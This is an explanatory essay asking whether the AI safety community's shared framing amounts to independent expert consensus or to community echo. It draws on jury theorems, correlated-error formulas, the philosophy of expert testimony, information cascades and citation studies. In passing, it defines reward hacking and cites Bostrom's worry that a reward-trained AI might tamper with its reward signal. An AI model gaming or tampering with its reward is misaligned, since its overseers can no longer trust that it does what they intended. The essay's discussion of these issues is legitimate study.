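# Whether the AI safety community's shared framing can be mistaken for neutral expert consensus

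## What is the question, and who belongs to the AI safety community?

News reports often say that "experts warn" artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Many of the people giving this warning belong to the AI safety community, an overlapping network of researchers, funders, forums and advocates who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. The gravest is existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in the community tend to share a framing, which is a choice of what the problem is, which words describe it and which questions matter.

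The "experts" in such a report could be a hundred people who each looked into the matter and reached the same view, or five who looked into it and ninety-five who trust them. The report would read the same either way, but a hundred separate judgements are far stronger evidence than five that others repeat.

### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose a newspaper reports that six engineers consider a dam unsafe. If each engineer inspected the dam with her own instruments and found the same crack, their agreement is a *knowledge-based consensus*, meaning that the best explanation for it is their evidence, not their ties to one another. If one of them had misread her gauge, the other five would still have reported the crack.

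Or perhaps only one engineer visited the dam. She wrote a memo, and the other five, who trained under her and trust her, repeat it in good faith. This is *community echo*, agreement that comes mostly from members repeating, trusting or selecting one another. Selection is the hardest to see. If she hires only engineers who already worry about dams, everyone in her office will agree even though no one there persuaded anyone else.

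*Media strategy* is planned effort by identifiable people to spread a view they are known to hold. For example, the residents below the dam might form an association, hire a press officer, find six engineers who already think the dam is unsafe, and send the newspaper a letter under the association's name. *Astroturfing* is an organised campaign that hides its sponsor and poses as spontaneous or independent support. It would be astroturfing if a construction firm that wanted the repair contract invented a group called Engineers for a Safe Valley, paid the six engineers to sign the letter, and kept its own name off the letterhead.

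Consensus and echo explain why people agree, while media strategy and astroturfing are ways of getting a view heard, so a single case can involve one of each. Engineers who each found the crack independently may well hire a press officer. A hidden sponsor may find it cheapest to pay for the travel of people who already sincerely echo one another. So a reporter who discovers the press officer has learned very little about how the six came to their view.

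### Who belongs

The AI safety community has no formal membership. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares it to a lump of play-doh and defines its members by their shared concerns, above all the fear that AI will end humanity. By that definition, it includes computer scientists, law professors and others from many countries, some of whom build AI and would lose money from strict rules. Frazier, himself a law professor, cites this variety as evidence against the charge that the community is insular.

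The variety is real, but using shared concern as the test for membership undercuts the argument. Members then agree on the concern by definition, and any outsider who comes to share it becomes a member. If membership is instead defined by ties (who employs, funds, trains and reads whom), it remains an open question whether members agree with each other and whether outsiders agree with them.

The name "AI safety" does not settle who belongs to the community either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, that AI safety consists of all projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find it in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Research on biased hiring software fits this definition but is usually called "AI ethics", a field that concentrates on harms AI already causes and that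 observers often contrast with AI safety. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety also expanded to include broader work, such as technical AI governance, after critics accused it of ideological homogeneity.

The worry itself is older than the network. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that ever more capable machines bring "the dominance of the machine" closer. The network began to form four decades later, from several directions:

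- **Online forums.** Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote at length about machines that improve themselves. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, a blogger who has known the scene for nearly twenty years, traces its growth from one blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006–07. Its later meeting place was the forum LessWrong.
- **Academic work on existential risk.** The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that pursues the making of paperclips at humanity's expense, in a 2003 paper. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016.
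- **Effective altruism.** This movement tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates it to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded a pledge to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Many adherents later moved into AI safety.
- **The AI companies.** DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic offered safety researchers jobs and computing power. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had by then turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted.

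*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) studied the forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions that connect these circles, and concluded that the circles have merged into one community. The ties are also personal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and date within the same small set of people. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety, so this account does not come from a hostile outsider.

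One count of staff at AI safety organisations found about 1,100 full-time jobs in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 were technical and 500 were in policy, governance and advocacy. The count leaves out university researchers who do the work without using the label, and it probably overstates the numbers at some broad institutes. It included only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Olson (2026), in the March newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reached a much higher figure for the companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her tally as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at those three companies and xAI. The fellowships that train newcomers were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone. A fair guess for the end of 2026 is that a few thousand people will do this for a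 living or be training to, with a larger number of donors and forum readers around them.

### Experts with a policy aim

Political scientists have a name for networks of this sort. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from any discipline, but they have four things in common:

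1. principled beliefs, which give them a moral reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it;
3. notions of validity, meaning internal standards for what counts as good evidence;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at the problem in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

The fourth item means that an epistemic community, by definition, wants something from government. Its members may be experts in what they know, but they are not neutral, because they favour an outcome. Haas says that economists as a whole are a profession, with common methods but no common cause, whereas the followers of Keynes could be an epistemic community, because they press for policies that follow from their shared view. Pressing for those policies doesn't make their economics wrong. The specialists who pushed governments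 to protect the ozone layer, one of the special issue's cases, were right about the chemistry. Haas adds that atmospheric scientists employed by a company stood by their findings against the company's immediate economic interest.

Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group by how it responds to contrary evidence. Members of an epistemic community who met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. Two pages later, however, he observes that members' institutional ties and informal networks strengthen their commitment and inhibit them from recanting. This is in tension with his first claim, since the ties that make a group effective also make it slow to notice it is wrong. Whether members withdraw or persist in a given case is an empirical question.

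Haas notes that outsiders may accept that a community has its own standards of evidence without being able to apply them. A journalist who cannot check an argument about machine goals falls back on counting how many experts agree, but that count doesn't show whether they reached the view independently or are repeating one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a code under which researchers would publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. Haas, who wrote that "knowledge is only accepted belief, not correct belief", studied experts' influence rather than whether their advice is correct.

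The AI safety community clearly has the shared values and policy aims that the definition requires, but its claim to recognised expertise is weaker. Until recently, most academics regarded the field as "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger, whom Transformer interviewed. Haas also expects members to agree on a knowledge base, and he classes groups whose knowledge is disputed with interest groups and social movements. Ahmed and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Internal disagreements need not disqualify the community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against their rivals. The AI safety community is probably an epistemic community in its technical core and closer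 to a social movement at its edges.

### Sincere, independent, right

Public argument about the community treats three separate questions as one: whether the speakers believe what they say, whether they judged independently, so that one person's view would have stayed the same if another's had been different, and whether what they say is true. Answering one does not settle the other two, as the dam example shows. In each row below, six engineers tell the newspaper that the dam is unsafe.

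| Sincere? | Independent? | Right? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Each inspects the dam and finds a real crack. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Each inspects the dam, but all six gauges come from one faulty batch. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Five trust a colleague who measured well. |
| Yes | No | No | Five trust a colleague who misread her gauge. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Each privately thinks the dam sound and lies in the hope of repair work, unaware of the others. All six have missed a crack. |
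| No | Yes | No | Each tells the same private lie, and the dam is sound. |
| No | No | Yes | A hidden sponsor hands all six a text that none of them believes. There happens to be a crack. |
| No | No | No | The sponsor hands out the same text, and the dam is sound. |

An echo usually belongs in the third or fourth row. The people in it mean what they say and often make sacrifices for it, so proving their sincerity doesn't answer the charge of echo, and proving an echo doesn't show that anyone lied or that the danger isn't real. These questions were often confused in the quarrel of September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. Forlini describes American officials attacking effective altruism to discredit the wider anxiety about AI, which moves from who the speakers are to whether the danger exists without an argument connecting the two.

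### What the agreement is supposed to be about

"Consensus on AI risk" can refer to at least three claims:

1. Severe risks from AI deserve more research than they get.
2. The probability that AI causes human extinction is some stated number, say 10%.
3. Companies and governments should slow the development of AI.

The first claim is easy to accept. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who believes the risk is that high has ample reason to want research. Suppose one researcher, Ana, puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and another, Ben, puts it at 50%. Both will sign a statement of the first claim, although they differ by a factor of fifty on the second. The third claim also depends on questions where knowing how AI works gives nobody special authority, such as how much delay would harm the sick and the poor, or whether rival countries would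 slow down too. Ana may favour slowing down because she thinks delay would do little harm, while Ben may oppose it because he expects less careful developers to take the lead.

Real members divide in the same way. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 specialists, who were asked open questions and encouraged to give their own views without deferring to others. They disagreed on important questions more than an outsider would probably guess. The split over what to do is even sharper. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) writes as someone alarmed by AI and complains that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies building it. McQue (2026), in a guide for radio listeners called *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise sorts the debate into a range of factions rather than two camps.

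If a newspaper quotes Ana and Ben together as experts who warn about AI, it reports the first claim accurately. But a reader might conclude that experts want to slow AI down, which is the third claim, and Ben rejects it.

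## When is agreement among experts evidence that they are right?

A newspaper reader who cannot inspect a dam has to rely on the engineers' agreement about it. How much that agreement should influence her depends on how reliable each engineer is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Reliability is easy to handle mathematically, but shared error is harder, and most of the disagreement among philosophers is about it.

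### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. He imagined a group voting between two answers, one of them correct, where each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. The probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If voters are more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is less likely to have a correct majority. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

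The theorem requires a strict kind of independence, which means that once you know the correct answer, learning one person's vote must not help you predict anyone else's. The six engineers judged separately, but they fail this condition because their gauges came from one faulty batch and gave them the same errors.

Real groups almost never meet the condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and blame it for the theorem's conclusion that huge crowds are infallible. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible. For example, if the evidence that everyone relies on is misleading in one case out of twenty, a bigger crowd is more likely to get the answer wrong in that case.

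In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in tension. In the gauge example, if we take the faulty reading as given, the engineers' remaining errors may well be unrelated, which would satisfy the independence premise. But an engineer with a faulty gauge is no longer more likely to be right than wrong, so the competence premise fails.

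### Ten witnesses, or one witness ten times

Condorcet's theorem is about how often majorities are right. The newspaper reader has a slightly different problem. She already had an opinion about the dam and must decide how much to revise that opinion after hearing ten people say the dam is cracked.

Suppose she initially gives the crack a 1% probability, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each witness is twice as likely to report the crack if it exists as if it doesn't, say 60% against 30%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each independent witness who reports the crack doubles her odds. Ten such witnesses multiply the odds by 1,024, to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

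Now suppose nine of the ten are repeating the first. The odds should then double only once, to 2 to 99, which is a probability of about 2%.

The 91% figure is also right only if she has heard from everyone the newspaper asked. If it asked twenty engineers and ten declined to say there was a crack, those ten silences are evidence too. On the figures above, an engineer stays silent 40% of the time if there is a crack and 70% of the time if there isn't, so each silence multiplies the odds of a crack by four-sevenths. With ten assertions and ten silences, the probability of a crack is just under 4%. Open letters list who signed but not who declined, so readers seldom have the information to make this correction.

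### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Most groups lie somewhere between ten separate witnesses and one witness with nine echoes. Statisticians have a formula for the middle ground. Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity, such as the depth of the crack. Their errors are of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates:

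effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If one person's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ²/*n*. A correlation of *r* between each pair of errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number of people is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

For an open letter with 1,300 signatories and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,300 divided by 130.9, or about 10. This is only a rough figure, because a signature is a yes-or-no act, not an estimate of a quantity. The table shows how quickly the effective number falls as the correlation rises.

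| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,300 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,300 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates can be no more accurate than the average of 1/*r* independent estimates, however many people take part. Each person's error has a private part, caused by something like an unsteady hand, and a part that everyone shares, caused by something like a gauge that reads too deep. Averaging cancels the private parts, because some people err upwards and others downwards, but it leaves the shared part unchanged. At a correlation of 0.1, the shared part makes up only a tenth of the variance, yet it makes the average of 1,300 people's estimates only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones.

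Where additional signatories come from therefore matters far more than how many there are. Another 1,300 from the same circle would raise the effective number from 9.93 to 9.97. Ten people from a different circle, with errors unrelated to the first group's, would raise it to about 15 if the reader weighted the two groups properly.

*r* is very hard to measure because it is a correlation between errors, and nobody can observe an error until the truth is known. Weather forecasters find out the next day, and they have thousands of past forecasts to check. People who estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe have no such record, and a correlation measured on their short-term forecasts might not carry over to their long-term ones. Counting how often people agree doesn't help much either, because good judges agree simply by being right. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, points out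 that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, whether or not they have influenced each other. Small errors in estimating *r* also change the result a lot, since 1,300 people are worth 93 independent opinions if the correlation is 0.01 but only ten if it is 0.1.

### Does a follower's opinion count?

The formula treats dependence as a number, but philosophers have argued about what dependence consists of. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and whether she should side with the larger camp. He doubted that she always should, and his first example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, yet it seems absurd to count them as extra support for his view. Rumours raise the same doubt, since a story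 does not become more credible just because four people repeat it, if all four accepted it uncritically from one source.

Goldman backs this up with a short proof. Call the claim H, the guru X and the follower Y. The force of their joint testimony is the probability that both believe H if H is true, divided by the probability that both believe it if H is false. That ratio splits into two factors:

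[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The first factor is the evidential weight of the guru X's word alone. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

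Y can meet this requirement by running a separate experiment, or by listening to X's reasons, looking for objections that X missed, and agreeing only after answering them. Goldman therefore thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because she may expect them to criticise one another. But he rejects relying on numbers alone. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

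Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster whose forecast is repeated by sensible people who know his record. These people may be poor forecasters themselves, but they are good judges of forecasters, so their trust in this one is a reason to trust him. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a handful of colleagues, their choice of those colleagues over the dissenters would be some evidence in those colleagues' favor.

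Coady is right about such people, but their agreement adds only limited support. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that the reader thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). If he forecasts rain, the probability of rain is 70%. A neighbour who approves of 80% of good forecasters and 20% of guessers now repeats the forecast. This makes it more likely that the forecaster is good, and raises the probability of rain to 82%. More neighbours who have each checked his record will raise it further, but never above 90%, because even a good forecaster is wrong one day in ten and the neighbours can't correct his mistakes by vouching for him.

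The example does not refute Goldman's proof either. The proof applies only to non-discriminating reflectors, and people who choose their forecaster well are not among them, because they are more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one. The remaining disagreement is about how many real followers choose this carefully. Coady is the more optimistic, and extends his argument to rumours, arguing that hearers drop implausible stories and pass on plausible ones. Alexandra doubts the extension to rumours, because hearers judge plausibility by what they already believe. This is how the blood libel, the lie that Jews murdered Christian children for ritual purposes, could flourish among medieval antisemites. Studies did find that workplace rumours were mostly accurate and became more accurate as they spread, but workers care whether such rumours are true, usually have someone nearby who knows,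 and learn which colleagues to trust.

Jennifer Lackey's *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) offers another argument against the principle that dependent opinions count for nothing. Barnett illustrates Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which a cheat peeks at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna has answered no, while Beth and Chad have answered yes, but Chad copied from Beth. Lackey would ask how he copied. If he first considered whether Beth was reliable, or looked over her working, his agreement carries some weight. If he simply parroted her, his way of forming beliefs is irrational, and his opinion is worthless for that reason. Lackey argues that neither case requires a special rule for dependent opinions.

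Barnett thinks the rule is still needed, and proposes deciding when it applies by asking whether someone who knew how Beth and Chad work could have predicted their agreement. If they were certain to agree, Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's. Suppose instead that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad copies her but catches and corrects half of her mistakes. They will not always agree, but when they do, the chance that their answer is right rises from 83% to 91%. Chad's agreement is therefore some evidence, but weaker than if he had worked separately and been as good as Beth, which would have raised the chance to 96%.

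A follower can disagree occasionally without being a critical one. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, but an outsider who already knows her answer learns nothing from his. So some disagreement within a group is weak evidence that its agreements are informative. It matters whether members are more likely to disagree when the group is wrong.

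### Agreeing without copying

People can make the same mistake without following one another. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who uses its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should still regard the two answers as equally likely, even if each of the millions discovered the strut method alone. Anyone who used that method on this chicken would get the same answer, so millions of matching judgments provide no more evidence than one.

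Unlike idealised users, real people sometimes misapply methods, so a second person using the same method adds some evidence. Alves and Posselt describe two experts who separately read the same new book and reach the same conclusion. A novice has more reason to believe the conclusion after hearing both, since one might have misread the book or missed a flaw in it. But hearing both does not protect her against an error in the book that neither expert has the means to detect.

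Copying and shared evidence therefore require different checks. If the engineers copied the one who visited the dam, someone should examine her work. If they all used the same make of gauge, re-examining any one engineer's work won't reveal a fault in the gauge, so someone should measure the dam with a different instrument.

Agreement among experts can be well founded even when they all rely on the same evidence. Chemists agree that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen because they all have access to the same excellent evidence. Each chemist's agreement isn't a separate proof, but the shared evidence is strong enough without one. Readers go wrong only when they treat the number of experts who agree as a measure of how strong the evidence is.

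### Information cascades

Careful people who listen to one another sensibly can also reach a consensus that is worthless as evidence. In what economists call an information cascade, people follow the choices of those before them and so add no information of their own. Coady grants that the work on cascades captures an important truth behind Goldman's principle.

Suppose a dam is as likely to be cracked as sound, and each engineer who inspects it takes a private reading that is right two times in three. The engineers announce their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the readings. An engineer whose information is evenly balanced goes by her own reading. If the first two say "cracked" and the third engineer's reading is "sound", she sensibly says "cracked" as well, because there are two readings against her one. The fourth knows that she would have said "cracked" whatever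 her reading, so he learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was. He and everyone after him therefore say "cracked" too, whatever their own readings.

A run of this kind settles on the wrong answer one time in five. The first two engineers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise their readings cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. If 101 engineers had written their readings down in secret, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. Because the engineers spoke in turn, most of their readings went unused, so a hundred unanimous verdicts may contain only two readings' worth of evidence.

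Unlike the guru's followers, each of these engineers weighs the evidence correctly and would have said something else if the first two verdicts had been different. This makes a cascade fragile, because one engineer with a visibly better gauge can reverse it. An open letter that shows who has already signed works like the spoken round, while an anonymous survey is closer to the secret ballot, as long as the respondents have not already heard one another's views.

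### Miller's three conditions

Readers still need a way to tell a good consensus from a bad one without redoing the science. The philosopher Boaz Miller offers the fullest proposal in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), which argues that a consensus is probably knowledge-based if knowledge is the best explanation of it. That means ruling out three other explanations: the group was right by luck, something systematically misled all its members, or they agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. Leading American geneticists did the last of these in 1956, when they issued a joint report on radiation that hid deep disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

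Miller also disputes Goldman's emphasis on separate routes to belief. Miller is right that scientists who argue with one another and divide up the work usually do better than isolated ones, even though their views come to depend on one another. A hundred physicists who each build one part of a detector know more together than any of them could alone, and a novice should trust their result more than a lone physicist's. But this doesn't give her a reason to count it as a hundred results instead of one very good one.

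In place of causal independence, Miller proposes three conditions that must hold together:

1. **Social calibration.** The parties share standards of evidence, basic formalism and assumptions about what exists, so that they really are agreeing on the same thing.
2. **Apparent consilience of evidence.** The consensus rests on several different kinds of evidence, and all of them seem to point the same way.
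3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

The calibration condition excludes agreement in wording alone. Miller's example is the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, where delegates accepted a common document that left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings. The condition also limits how much anyone may infer from a real consensus. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways have a consensus only on its mathematics. Similarly, Ana and Ben agree only that research is needed. But people can be well calibrated with one another and still be wrong, as astrologers are. A training course that teaches newcomers the same terms and standards meets the condition, and it may also teach them the same mistakes.

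Consilience guards against errors peculiar to one method, just as a second type of microscope shows whether a pattern is in the sample or was produced by the first microscope. Miller asks only that the evidence *appear* to agree, because experts have no single accepted way of weighing mixed evidence. If a group has ignored or suppressed evidence, that counts against it, but a layperson cannot notice the omission. If she could survey the evidence well enough to find what was missing, she would hardly need the consensus. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller makes the related complaint that accounts relying on evidence alone give her no additional reason to believe experts when they agree.

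Diversity is easier for an outsider to check. Miller asks the reader to imagine a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by epidemiology, chemistry and other apparently sound research. If tobacco companies turned out to have supported all of it, knowledge would no longer be the best explanation of the agreement, however well the results fitted together. Miller reports an objection from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, that diversity matters only as a means to including all the evidence and judging it by several criteria. Stegenga thinks stricter methods of assessment could achieve this, and that too much diversity would weaken them. He may be right in principle, but a newspaper reader can find out who paid for a study far more easily than she can judge its methods.

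Miller's own history of stomach ulcers shows a further gap in the diversity condition, which is that members of a diverse group can reach the same wrong answer for different reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. An eminent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were to blame, and standard physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies sold antacids that patients took for years, and had little interest in a disease that one course of antibiotics would cure. These separate influences on different people all happened to favor the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to make his case, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Checking a group for diversity would not reliably prevent such errors, because nobody can list in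 advance every kind of difference that might matter.

All three conditions come in degrees, and Miller sets no threshold for any of them, so they support only a judgement of likelihood. He also insists that a consensus that fails them may still be correct. When a consensus fails them, the agreement itself adds no support, and the claim must rest on the reasons its defenders can give.

### Why some groups don't hear the objection

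Whether an outsider can correct a group's reasoning by pointing out a flaw depends on whether the group is an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber, a distinction C. Thi Nguyen draws in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In an epistemic bubble, members do not hear other relevant voices. This can happen without anyone intending it, just because people read what their friends read. In an echo chamber, members do hear other voices but have learned to distrust them. They also place inflated trust in insiders, and they must accept some core beliefs to belong.

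Exposure to outside views can burst a bubble, because its members lack only information, but it may do harm in an echo chamber. If leaders have warned that outsiders will attack the group's beliefs out of malice or ignorance, each attack confirms the warning and members trust their leaders more. Nguyen thinks members usually need to rebuild trust in outsiders before they can escape.

Community echo is broader than either idea. The five engineers who repeated their colleague's memo had no grudge against outsiders and might have welcomed a second inspection.

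Distrust of outsiders isn't enough to identify an echo chamber, either, since doctors rightly distrust homeopaths. Whether such distrust is well founded depends on how the outsiders lost credibility. Their claims may have failed when tested, or they may only have disagreed with the group.

### A measured case

Repetition usually leaves no record, but scientists cite their sources, so Steven Greenberg could map how a belief spread. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), in the medical journal BMJ, he traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscle produces beta amyloid, a protein better known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscle. Greenberg collected every English-language paper on the claim that he could find in PubMed, the main index of medical research.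 The 242 papers he found were linked by 675 citations relevant to the claim.

Few of those papers contained original data on the question. Four early papers supported the claim and six contained data that weakened or refuted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this early evidence. Greenberg called this citation bias. He also described amplification, in which review articles and other papers with no data of their own cited the supportive papers and then one another, eventually creating 220,553 separate citation chains in the claim's favour. A third process, which he called invention, included citing the claim as fact when the cited paper had offered it as a hypothesis.

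The lopsided count could be justified if the six neglected papers were worse, but citing a hypothesis as though it were an established fact is harder to excuse. Greenberg studied a single claim in a small field, so his figures do not show how common the pattern is, and a map of citations cannot settle what the protein does to muscle. His findings do show that a large and apparently authoritative literature can rest on very little evidence. He also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. He found the same distortions there, which some applicants had used to justify their requests for money.

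## How did the community come to describe the problem in the same way?

Greenberg could follow a belief through the medical literature because each paper listed its sources. The ideas of AI safety spread largely through blogs, reading groups and conversations, which leave a less complete record. In a 2024 study, Ahmed and colleagues tried to reconstruct how these ideas spread. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. She decides to make AI risk her career, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Then she realises that one community has informed most of her big decisions and increasingly shapes what journalists and policymakers think about AI.

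Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team chose its subject because of a charitable fund that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up in 2022. She wanted to see what the fund would do for a close-knit group she had been running into since graduate school. In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she explained that the team started from the fund's grants to find out who does AI safety work, and that she also interviewed people in the field.

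The study shows that overlapping groups of people use the four channels it examines (forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions), and that community members have spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. It only suggests that the channels produced the members' beliefs. To show that, researchers would need to know what a student thought before she joined a campus group, and what similar students who never joined think now. The team also decided not to explore parallel communities in depth, so the study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

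The community barely responded to the study. When someone posted its introduction on LessWrong, it received three comments. None discussed the findings, and one complained that the text was hard to read.

### Books and words

Ahmed told Overthink that newcomers tend to read the same few books: *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's works on effective altruism and the far future. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction with helping to draw them into the field.

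Newcomers who learn from the same reading list can all pick up the same mistake. Nine of the 17 specialists whom Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* worried that the field leans too heavily on the theoretical arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. One of them, the researcher Alex Turner, cited the warning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that a system trained by reward will try to maximise the reward itself, perhaps by tampering with the signal. Turner says that some systems may turn out that way, but that the training method does not make this inevitable.

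In 2023 a community member warned fellow organisers about weak arguments in outreach and listed this same assumption among them. The warning cited an essay by Turner, so it is not clearly independent of Turner's criticism.

Evan Hubinger, another of McLean's interviewees, defended the early theorists, arguing that they had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best work available. He now thinks the best work is all empirical.

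The vocabulary also narrows what people discuss. Members ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, as if the danger were a single event with a single probability. Many of McLean's interviewees disliked being asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a habit of defining AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. Under that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is not a safety expert, so a poll of safety experts will leave her out. A reader who replied to Transformer's article on insularity wrote that researchers who talk mainly to one another never develop language that outsiders can follow.

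### Forums with voting

On LessWrong, readers vote posts up or down, and votes from users with high scores count for more. Early voters therefore influence which arguments later readers see, much as the first engineers to speak influence the rest in a cascade. The more selective Alignment Forum admits only authors who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, so a critic who wants to post there must first win over the people she means to criticise. According to Transformer, working on alignment for a living is not enough to be admitted.

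Members defend the forums for their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, told Transformer that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Readers on the forums do argue in detail and in good faith, and that can improve a claim, as Goldman allowed, but it is different from repeating the experiment. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the author checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person judged the papers. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

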